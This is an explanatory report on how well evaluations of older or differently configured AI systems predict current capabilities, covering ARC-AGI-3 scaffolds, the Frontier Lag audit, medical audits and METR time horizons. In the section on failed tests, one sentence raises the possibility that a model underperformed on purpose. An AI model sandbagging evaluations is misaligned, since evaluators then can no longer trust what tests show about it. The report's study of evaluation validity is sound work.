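# How well evaluations of older or unrepresentative AI systems predict what current systems can do

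## What exactly does an evaluation result describe?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Researchers give the system tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or games, and score what it produces. AI companies run these tests before they release a product, and outside evaluators and government institutes run their own. If a system does well at hacking or biology, its developer may make it decline such work for the general public, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Each result comes from one system, set up in one way and tested on one date, but the people who cite it mostly want to know about something else, such as the model that came out last month, the product they use, or AI in general.

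The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows how far apart the two can be. It is a collection of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a handful of possible moves and gets no instructions, so has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that built the test, reported that people could solve every game, while frontier models (the most capable available at the time) scored under 1% in March 2026. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to figures Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

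These percentages measure how efficiently a model completes levels compared with people. For each level completed, the foundation awards (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the number of moves a typical successful human player needed and *a* is the number the model took, with a cap for models that beat the human figure. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person earns 25% for the level, and the attempt ends once it has taken five times as many. A score of 0.5% therefore reflects slow or unfinished play rather than a win in one of every 200 games.

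Both the models and the setup changed between the March scores and November's 100%. The standard setup gives every company's models the same bare interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The interface discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters it dropped the oldest moves too, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products use, one that retains the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. ARC Prize now reports results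 under both setups, beginning with *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model, 2026 | Games | Standard setup | With OpenAI's context settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March | semi-private | 0.2% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | semi-private | 7.8% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

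Differences down the standard column come mainly from newer models, and differences along a row come from the setup. On the bare interface, the score rose from 0.2% to 70.3% over eight months as new models came out. With the same model, OpenAI's settings added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This gain varies by model, so no fixed number of points can be added to an old score to bring it up to date, and it remains unknown how much of GPT-5.4's failure in March came from the interface.

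When both the model and the test setup change, the difference in scores can't be credited to the model alone. ARC Prize lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, eight weeks apart, but GPT-6 also had a new setup. It is just as easy to give the setup all the credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the software around the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% with much the same settings, so the higher score took both the new model and the new setup.

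### The parts of a tested system

In everyday use, "model" can mean several things. Strictly, the model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns input into output. Developers save copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. A product name refers to one checkpoint or to several in succession.

A model on its own only produces output. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives the model tools, manages how much of its earlier work it can still see, and turns its text into actions. The configuration is everything about the system apart from the model: the scaffold, prompts, tools, reasoning setting, computing budget, and the safeguards that make a model decline certain requests. Changing any one of these can change a result. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting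 alone.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of copies that criticise one another's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do when better elicited.

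The tested system is the model together with its configuration. The target system is the one a reader or decision-maker wants to draw a conclusion about, and a tested system is representative if its results carry over to the target for that conclusion. When both systems go by the same name, readers can miss the inference from one to the other. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) gives the case of a developer who tests "the model" and a customer who uses "the model", where the shared term makes it look as though the test covered the customer's product. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, is stricter and argues that a claim about a model's abilities that omits how the testers elicited them is only a claim about a testing configuration. The statement "GPT-6 Astra scores 17.5%", without the configuration, would have been true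 but would have misled almost everyone who read it.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Age, the mismatch readers think of first, does not make results outdated at a steady rate. The first models to follow the March leaders did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, whose predecessor had scored 0.50%. Scores then reached 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September. A reader who knew only that a result was four months old could not have told whether it still held.

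A tested model can also be a weaker member of the target's family. Companies sell models in several sizes under one version number, and a study may use the cheaper one. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 54.9%, while the larger Astra scored 70.3%. The gap between two of Anthropic's models is wider. ARC Prize lists 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, dated September 2026, and 2.82% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, dated October. Some of that gap may come from the setup, but Haiku was still the weaker model despite its later date.

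The configuration may differ while the model stays the same, as it does along the rows of the table. A laboratory may test the model with better or worse tools than the public has.

Finally, a company may never release the version that evaluators tested. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A test of that model would describe a system that the public could not use. A milder form of this problem arises whenever evaluators test an early checkpoint and the company then continues training the model.

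A hurried evaluation may fail to show what even the tested system can do. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release.

Researchers use two terms for the ways a sound-looking result can mislead. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, defines both. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it names. External validity is whether a result obtained under test conditions holds elsewhere.

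The first difficulty affected an earlier test in the ARC series. Its puzzles use numbers to represent colours, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct number for each colour in its reasoning although nobody had told it which was which. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as a sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training, in which case a high score would partly measure practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes generalisation to other AI system versions under external validity, alongside generalisation to other populations, tasks and organisations. All four mismatches are failures of external validity.

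### What a success and a failure can support

People draw three main conclusions from evaluations: that a system can do something, that it cannot, and that one model is better than another. The same score may be good evidence for one of these conclusions and poor evidence for another.

Suppose a model either passes or fails a test. Let *q*₁ be the probability that it passes if it has the ability being tested, and *q*₀ the probability that it passes without that ability, through luck, leaked answers or a grading fault. A pass multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by *q*₁/*q*₀, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through this arithmetic for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of other abilities.

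Suppose that *q*₀, the chance that an incapable model passes, is 1%. With good elicitation, a capable model passes 90% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 90, and a failure cuts them to about a tenth. If the setup is poor and a capable model passes only 10% of the time, a pass still multiplies the odds by ten, but a failure only reduces them to 91% of what they were. So a fair success supports "it can do X" even when the setup was poor, while a failure supports "it cannot do X" only if elicitation was adequate.

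Repeating the test helps less when the same defect spoils every attempt, because in Kaur's formula the effect of a failure compounds only across independent attempts. A hundred more games on an interface that discards the model's reasoning would mostly have reproduced the first few. The model may also have refused, misread the prompt or run out of budget. It may even have underperformed on purpose. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) raises this possibility in arguing that a developer's evaluation sets a lower bound on capability and never an upper one.

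Negative results are still evidence, and Kaur argues against people who treat them as worthless. If a risky model gives harmful output once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one does so once in 200, then seeing no harmful output in 520 prompts raises the odds that a model is the acceptable one by a factor of about 14. If both rates are ten times lower, the same result raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3. The strength of a negative result depends on how likely the procedure was to reveal the behaviour if it was present.

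Treating a score as a lower bound also requires care. A fair success shows that the model can do the task in at least one configuration, but a person using a plain chat window may not get as much out of it. Some successes are also not fair. The ARC Prize Foundation published a harness that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human moves, to show that such a score can be meaningless. In a less extreme case, researchers hired by the foundation built harnesses around three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The earlier zero on TR87 had not shown that the model was unable to read the grid or use the controls, and the 97.1% did not show that it could handle unfamiliar games.

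Evaluators can produce a milder version of this by accident if they adjust their prompts on the same questions they later use for the reported score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises them to tune on one part of a test, typically 70 to 80% of the items, and keep the rest unseen for the final score.

OpenAI's settings for ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, are meant for its models in general, and its products use them. The 100% score would therefore overstate a target system's performance only if that system ran without those settings.

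A system can also succeed at a task but be too expensive for ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard setup cost $26,098 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The run established an ability, but a forecast of what AI will do in offices or in the hands of criminals also depends on whether anyone would pay that price for it.

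Comparisons between models are the hardest of the three conclusions to support, because there are two defensible ways to make them. Evaluators can give both models the same setup or give each the setup that suits it best. The network advises that scoring should always be the same, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do.

The choice can reverse a ranking. In the official ARC-AGI-3 results in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI then published its own result of 38.3% for Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's had. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both sides had a point, but the 38.3%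 and 30.2% scores can't be used to rank the models because they came from different scaffolds and different sets of games. The official scores also didn't establish which model was better when each ran as its developer intended.

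## How far behind the newest models are the ones that published studies test?

Much of what doctors, teachers and officials read about AI's abilities comes from academic studies, which take much longer to appear than leaderboard scores. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford University study that found AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how people phrased their questions. The participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, but by the time Axios wrote about the study, ChatGPT was using GPT-5.2.

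David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor tried to measure how common this is. For *Frontier Lag*, whose latest version dates from September 2026, they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. The search returned 112,303 records, of which 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and grouped everything else together.

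A language model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, extracted from each title and abstract the models tested and whether the conclusion concerned those models or AI in general. For the 4,766 papers with an accessible full text, it also looked for the test date and the settings. Two people labelled a sample to check its work. They agreed on a paper's main model only 72% of the time, so the study applied a mechanical rule instead and used the most capable model in each paper.

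The model tested in the median paper scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model available to the public when the test was run. This gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

### What ten points on the index means

The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because the best models eventually score close to 100% on it. The index uses models that took several tests to link those tests together, which lets researchers compare models that took different ones.

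Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together, then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' capabilities are meaningful. It includes only models with at least four informative benchmark scores.

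The formula converts the audit's gap of 10.45 points into expected test scores. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If an older model scores 50% on both, a model 10.45 points ahead should score about 70% on WeirdML and 90% on ARC-AGI.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the median gap of 10.45 points by comparing two models from one company. In the data they used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, scored 149.9. The median gap is about 1.3 times the difference between those scores. It amounts to roughly ten months of progress, since the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period they studied.

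A single number hides some detail. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the index has to give up an easily interpreted unit to combine so many benchmarks. Specialised models can also score low despite being good in their own field. This hardly affects the audit, because only 11 of the 12,668 papers with a measurable gap had a coding specialist as their main model, and none had a medical or legal one.

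Uncertainty about individual scores matters more. Epoch AI now puts GPT-3.5 Turbo's June 2023 version at 113, with a 90% interval from 105 to 118. Averaging over thousands of papers doesn't remove that error, because the same few models recur. In 1,333 papers the gap is exactly 12.63 points, nearly always the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo's score and GPT-4's. But the median paper also trails on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on this one index.

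### How firm is the headline figure?

Only 18.4% of the full texts state when the researchers ran their test. For the other papers, the assumed test date is 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that state a usable date and test a model with an index score, the median gap is 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure.

| How the gap is calculated | Median gap, index points |
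|---|---|
| Main method, test assumed 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| Test assumed on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Test assumed 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state their test date | 3.52 |
| Unversioned "ChatGPT" counted as the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 |
| Papers mentioning unversioned "ChatGPT" left out | 7.49 |

The assumed dates could account for much of the difference. The 180 days approximate the usual wait between submitting a paper and publishing it, but researchers run their tests before they submit. The true interval for a journal article is probably longer, so the rule may compare its model with rivals that didn't exist when the tests were run. Researchers post preprints without waiting for peer review, so 180 days is probably too long for them, and the rule may leave out newer rivals that were already available. The audit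 reports a median gap of 12.63 points for journals and 2.91 for preprints, and some of that contrast may come from applying the same rule to both.

Selection may also contribute. A test date appears in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of coding papers, and papers on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are more likely to give one. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful to choose a recent model. Applying the 180-day rule to the 746 dated papers and comparing the result with their true dates would help separate these explanations.

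The name "ChatGPT" has covered many models. When a paper gave no version, the authors counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could check this in 189 papers whose full text named the model. The assumption made the gap too large in 119 of them and never made it too small. Yet correcting the models for those papers left the overall median at 10.45. The 2.21 in the table is based on the opposite extreme, that everyone had the best model ChatGPT offered, including to paying users.

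The gap stays above zero under all of these assumptions, so the typical study tests a model behind the frontier. The size of the gap is much less certain. It is an estimated three or four months of progress based on the dated papers, and ten months based on the main method.

The growth of 4.07 points a year was uneven. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a likely reason for the jump after 2024. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Researchers were slow to switch to them, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026.

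### Age, tier and missing settings

*Frontier Lag* divides the problem into three parts. Temporal lag is how much older the tested model is than the best one available at the time. Tier lag comes from testing the weaker of two models that a company released at about the same time, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. The third part is model configuration that a study doesn't report.

The tier figure is a median difference of 12.63 points across 4,014 papers for which a stronger sibling, released within 90 days of the tested model, was available. The difference could only be positive, because a paper was counted only if the sibling scored higher. Of these papers, 2,588 involve a single pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose recorded dates are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day, to match OpenAI's announcement, lowers the median to 8.54.

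The 10.45-point gap leaves out any further loss from a poor setup, because the index uses each model's best result on each benchmark. Readers usually can't estimate that loss either, because papers rarely report all the relevant settings. Among full texts that tested models capable of reasoning, 21.2% report whether reasoning was on. Among those that tested models capable of using tools, 5.6% report whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers report every setting that applied to their model.

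An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of naming the model tested. This estimate is corrected for errors by the extraction model, which flagged only about 42% of abstracts and missed roughly a quarter of the cases that human coders identified. Using only one coder's labels would give 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. The odds that an abstract generalizes this way are rising by about 23% a year.

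Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, to show how several modest losses could combine. They multiply Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% by nine fractions, one for each way of weakening the system. Four of these are 0.90 for weaker reasoning, 0.88 for a lower tier, 0.53 for a poorer scaffold and 0.69 for the loss of tools, which together leave 29% of the original score. The other five average about 0.84 and reduce this to 12%, which gives a score of 9.9%.

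The multiplication assumes that each loss is independent of the others. But a scaffold helps a model largely by giving it tools, so counting a poor scaffold and missing tools separately may count the same loss twice. Longer reasoning might also make up for some of what a simple scaffold lacks. In other cases, two weaknesses together could lower performance by more than the product implies.

The fractions also mix changes in configuration with changes of model. The reasoning step goes from Opus 4.6 to the older Opus 4, the tier step continues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the scaffold step ends at Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The step labelled "tools" then compares that model with GPT-4o in the same scaffold, without removing any tools. On Epoch AI's current scores, these four steps cover about 26 index points of difference between models. Six of the nine fractions are estimates based on the nearest published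 comparisons. The 12% is meant as an illustration and doesn't measure how much a typical study underestimates AI.

### What the medical audits add

Medicine has the most independent checks of this lag. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed. They measured the time between the release of the newest model named in a study's title or abstract and the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026.

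Some of that rise was inevitable, because a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter and the average age increases unless researchers switch to newer models. By the paper's calculation, the average would have reached almost 33 months if the mix of models had stayed as it was in 2023. Switching to newer models offset 56% of the increase that would otherwise have occurred. The figures in *Frontier Lag* suggest a similar pattern for capability. If the frontier rose by 12.5 points a year while the gap widened by 4.07 points a year, the models in published studies improved about two-thirds as fast as the frontier.

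The randomised trials, usually the strongest medical evidence, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this is because of the models chosen, not because trials are slow. They point out that 62% of trials used a discontinued model family, against 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

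The small sample and the method's handling of slow trials both weaken this argument. Only 22 trials fall into that last group, and 11 of them name GPT-4. The method treats each study as if it tested the newest release in its model family at the time of publication, so a trial that used an early GPT-4 and took two years to publish would look as current as one that used a later version. A slow trial is also more likely to finish after its model family has been discontinued, and the delay is then counted as a poor choice of model. The authors accept that they haven't ruled out an effect of slow research.

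*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), another medical audit that *Frontier Lag* summarises, found 4,609 evaluations but only 19 prospective randomised trials. About two-thirds of the models tested came from OpenAI, so general claims about "AI in medicine" rest heavily on one company's products.

Ko and colleagues (2025) checked 159 papers in leading medical journals. Almost 97% reported the model version, but only 51% reported the date of the queries and 6% reported whether the model had web access. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that just half of randomised trials identified the version, but they searched only titles and abstracts, which probably explains much of the difference. Leading journals seem to report dates more often than medical papers in general, but in about half of their papers readers still can't tell when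 the model was queried.

### Why researchers test older models

Slow publication can't directly explain the headline gap of 10.45 points, because Gringras and Salahshoor measure it at the time of the test. Delay can inflate that figure only where the assumed test date is wrong. Slow publication does make studies older by the time people read them. Assuming no delay amounts to measuring the gap on publication day, which raises it to 14.84 points.

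Testing can also be delayed because researchers running a trial may have to commit to a model in their protocol, get approval and recruit participants before they collect any data. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials could be designed to let researchers replace the model along the way.

Cost and access probably matter too, but nobody has measured how much. *Frontier Lag* planned to compare each study with the best model at an affordable price, but dropped the comparison because historical prices were unavailable. In the 4,014 papers from the tier results, researchers used one company's models when that company had a better one on the market, so price, a free version or habit seems a more likely explanation than having no access to the company's models. The paper proposes a reporting checklist and grant funding for access to newer models.

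The audit's main analysis found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions were further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, a pattern that might be expected if older models were making researchers too pessimistic. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, and they point out that a study isn't wrong just because it tested an older one. A paper on GPT-4o may describe GPT-4o accurately, and its finding may still hold for later models, but confirming that would take a new test, because the index gap doesn't measure it.

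## How well do results from older models predict newer ones?

Scores from older models go out of date fastest, but a study with badly outdated scores can still be right about which tasks are hardest or what kinds of mistakes to expect. New kinds of training can change the order of difficulty. It is harder to predict which mistakes will persist, because some that every leading model made in early 2026 had gone by the autumn, while others remain.

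### How quickly a score goes out of date

Percentage scores are a poor way to measure how evaluation results age, because they stop rising near 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead estimates the length of task a model can complete. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and uses the time they need as the measure of each task's length and difficulty. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours, because models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

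*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. If horizons double every *d* months, the newest models' horizon is 2^(*t*/*d*) times the one in a result that is *t* months old. The table applies this formula to the 3.6-month estimate and to two slower trends, which METR (2026) calculated in January when it revised its task set.

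| Doubling time | Factor after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 131 days (models since 2023, January 2026 estimate) | 2.6 | 6.9 | 18 |
| 197 days (models since 2019, January 2026 estimate) | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 |

The calculation assumes that progress kept the same pace throughout, that testers gave both models an adequate token budget, and that the older model was at the frontier when researchers tested it. The typical model in a published study was not at the frontier when tested. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, the median gap of 10.45 points in *Frontier Lag* means the frontier horizon was already about four times as long as the tested model's on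 the day of the test. For papers that stated their test date, the gap was 3.52 points, which gives a factor of 1.6. After another year at the November rate, the factor would be between 16 and 43. These factors describe ability on software tasks, and many of the papers tested something else.

A model whose horizon is ten times as long is less than ten times as likely to succeed at a given task. METR's curve has roughly the form 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is now the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, according to Naam. These figures imply that *b* is about 1.

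With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task 20% of the time and a fifteen-minute task 89% of the time. A successor with a twenty-hour horizon would complete the eight-hour task 71% of the time and the fifteen-minute task 99% of the time. A year-old finding that AI usually succeeds at the fifteen-minute task would still be right, but a finding from the same time that it usually fails at the eight-hour task would be wrong.

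### How reliable is the trend?

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are uncertain. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that its test set has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks can often double or halve a model's estimated horizon. Fitting other reasonable curves to the data would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

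The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, such as those that arise when few people attempted a task or none succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

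If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is also half as long, but the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. An error confined to the harder tasks would distort the trend. For example, METR may have had more skilled people attempt those tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's January revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

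The trend may not apply outside METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained software tasks that can be scored automatically. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Naam compares estimated time horizons with records of AI use inside two companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear or unsolvable requests. Estimates based on the Epoch index were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the discrepancy arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the area might be up to ten times faster.

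The pace of improvement may carry over to real work better than the level of performance does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds of success halve when a task doubles in length, as the value of *b* above implies, the horizon for this work doubled every four or five months, which is close to METR's rate. However, Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success, so METR's trend may be less informative about work that has to be reliable.

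### Do the same tasks stay difficult?

A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, and a test that is hard for strong models is usually hard for weaker ones too. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores between models. The Epoch index relies on this consistency when it assigns each benchmark a single difficulty for all models.

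Results from older models predict overall performance better than performance on individual tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was in the middle of that range, but users couldn't have used it to tell which tasks GPT-5 would complete. Similarly, Owen was able to predict combined performance on a large collection of tasks but not performance on each one.

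Success rates also vary by kind of task within a single occupation. In OpenAI's records, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them and 25% of those for writing code for the systems that run finished models. A newer model could improve by a different amount on each kind of task, so we couldn't work out its success rate on any one of them from the average improvement.

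### Forecasting a newer model's score

The simplest forecasting method extends the trend in scores over release dates. Forecasters take the best score achieved up to each date, fit an S-shaped curve to these scores and read off its value at a later date. The curve has the form *y* = σ(*ax* + *b*), where *x* is the date, *y* is the score and σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) keeps the prediction between 0 and 100%.

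Pimpale and colleagues compared this with a method that first predicts general capability:

1. They fit a straight line, *z* = *cx* + *d*, that predicts the general capability *z* of frontier models from their release dates.
2. They fit an S-shaped curve, *y* = σ(*ez* + *f*), that predicts a benchmark score from general capability, using weaker models as well as frontier ones.
3. They extend the line to a future date and put the resulting capability into the curve.

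They measured general capability using either the shared factor behind benchmark scores or the model's Chatbot Arena rating. Estimating general capability first helps because few frontier models have been tested on any particular benchmark, whereas the relationship between capability and score can be estimated from all the models that have.

To test the methods, the researchers fitted them to the older models in a set of 38 and predicted the scores of later frontier models on six benchmarks. The typical error was 12.5 percentage points when they used release date alone, 9.5 when they used the Chatbot Arena rating as an intermediate step, and 8.2 when they used the shared factor instead. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

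Forecasters also have to specify how well testers will elicit the model's abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made two forecasts for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast, based only on results from the simple scaffold, was 54%. The high-elicitation forecast, which added the best public results, was 87%. For Cybench, a hacking test on which developers had put less work into scaffolds, the forecasts were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%.

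Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026, scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which Gringras and Salahshoor used as the starting point for their calculation. The high-elicitation forecast was about six points too high, which is good for a prediction made eleven months earlier. But the score was fairly easy to predict, because the S-shaped curve flattens near the top and even a large error about capability changes the predicted score only slightly. The 54% forecast is harder to check, since that would require running newer models in the same simple scaffold with its 50-message limit.

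### A forecast that changed overnight

Time horizons have no upper limit, so errors in predicting capability are easier to see. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model. In February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict its results for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from benchmark scores already public. The forecaster added four benchmarks to Epoch AI's index, recalculated every model's capability, and fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon for eight recent models. The line matched the known horizons of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well.

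The forecaster's social media followers had guessed 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 on average. The calculation gave a far higher number, mainly because of the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, which ranked as the hardest benchmark in the index. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had chosen to publish its most flattering scores, so they distrusted this result and guessed about 8.7 hours instead.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of results. Adding them made ARC-AGI-2 appear easier relative to the other benchmarks and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming test, appear more difficult. The forecast for Opus 4.6 dropped below the one for GPT-5.3 Codex, although nothing about Opus had changed, and both were below the 11 hours predicted for Gemini. Each new model had so few scores that adding one model's results changed the estimated difficulty of the tests, and therefore the forecast.

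METR published its measurement of Opus 4.6 on the day the forecaster posted this revision. The first figure was about 14.5 hours, which METR corrected to about 12 in March. The revised forecast of less than 11 hours was therefore too low, but the measurement is too imprecise for us to conclude much about the method. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives METR's range as 5 to 66 hours, which also includes the followers' guess.

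Expert judgement has had mixed results too. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that Cotra, a METR researcher, revised her forecasts for software agents a month after making them because she had underestimated their progress. About a dozen METR staff did better in an informal poll. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the longest time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

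### When the pace changes

All these methods assume that the relationship between time and capability will stay the same, but it has already changed at least once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted the performance of models released after those it was fitted to. Three of the four measures (the Epoch index, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests) showed strong evidence of acceleration.

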